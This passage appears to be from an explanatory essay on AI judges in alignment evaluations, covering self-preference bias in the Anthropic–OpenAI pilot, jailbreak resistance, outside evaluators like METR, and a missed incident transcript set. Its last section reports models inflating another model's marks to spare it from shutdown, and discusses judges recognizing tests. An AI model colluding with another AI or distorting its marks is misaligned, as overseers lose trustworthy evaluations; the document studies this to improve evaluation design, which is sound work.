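*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* lists as a limitation that Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score its results. o3 still scored as better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than the Claude models, particularly in helping with simulated misuse. Any favoritism by the Claude judges was therefore too weak to put Opus 4 ahead of o3, though it could have narrowed o3's lead or widened the gap with the other three OpenAI models.

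VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Agreement between the two competitors is stronger evidence than either result alone, because a simple preference for their own models would have pushed their results in opposite directions.

Replacing the judge would have left two other possible sources of unfair advantage in place. For one of its tests, OpenAI reused prompts that people had developed by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which may have made Claude look better. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

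### Outside evaluators

In 2026, developers also began letting outside evaluators, the human counterpart of outside AI judges, work inside their companies. This addresses a weakness of most external testing, where outsiders see only what the developer shows them.

The conditions of access affect how independent such an evaluation can be. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and was not paid for the work. It used ordinary programming access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. For a fuller picture, METR refers readers to its separate assessment of Anthropic, which used much more internal information.

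Outside evaluators can also help before they judge anything. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. While preparing material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A recusal rule could not have helped find it, because no judge had seen those transcripts.

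### When a low mark has consequences for the candidate

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models have inflated another model's marks when low marks would have led to its shutdown. Recusing only related models would not prevent this, because a judge can respond to the consequences for a candidate even if they share no developer or lineage. Evaluators can avoid telling the judge how its marks will be used, and can test whether the marks change when the stated consequences change. Hiding the consequences may become less effective as models get better at recognizing tests, since a judge that recognizes a safety evaluation may infer what a failing mark would lead to.
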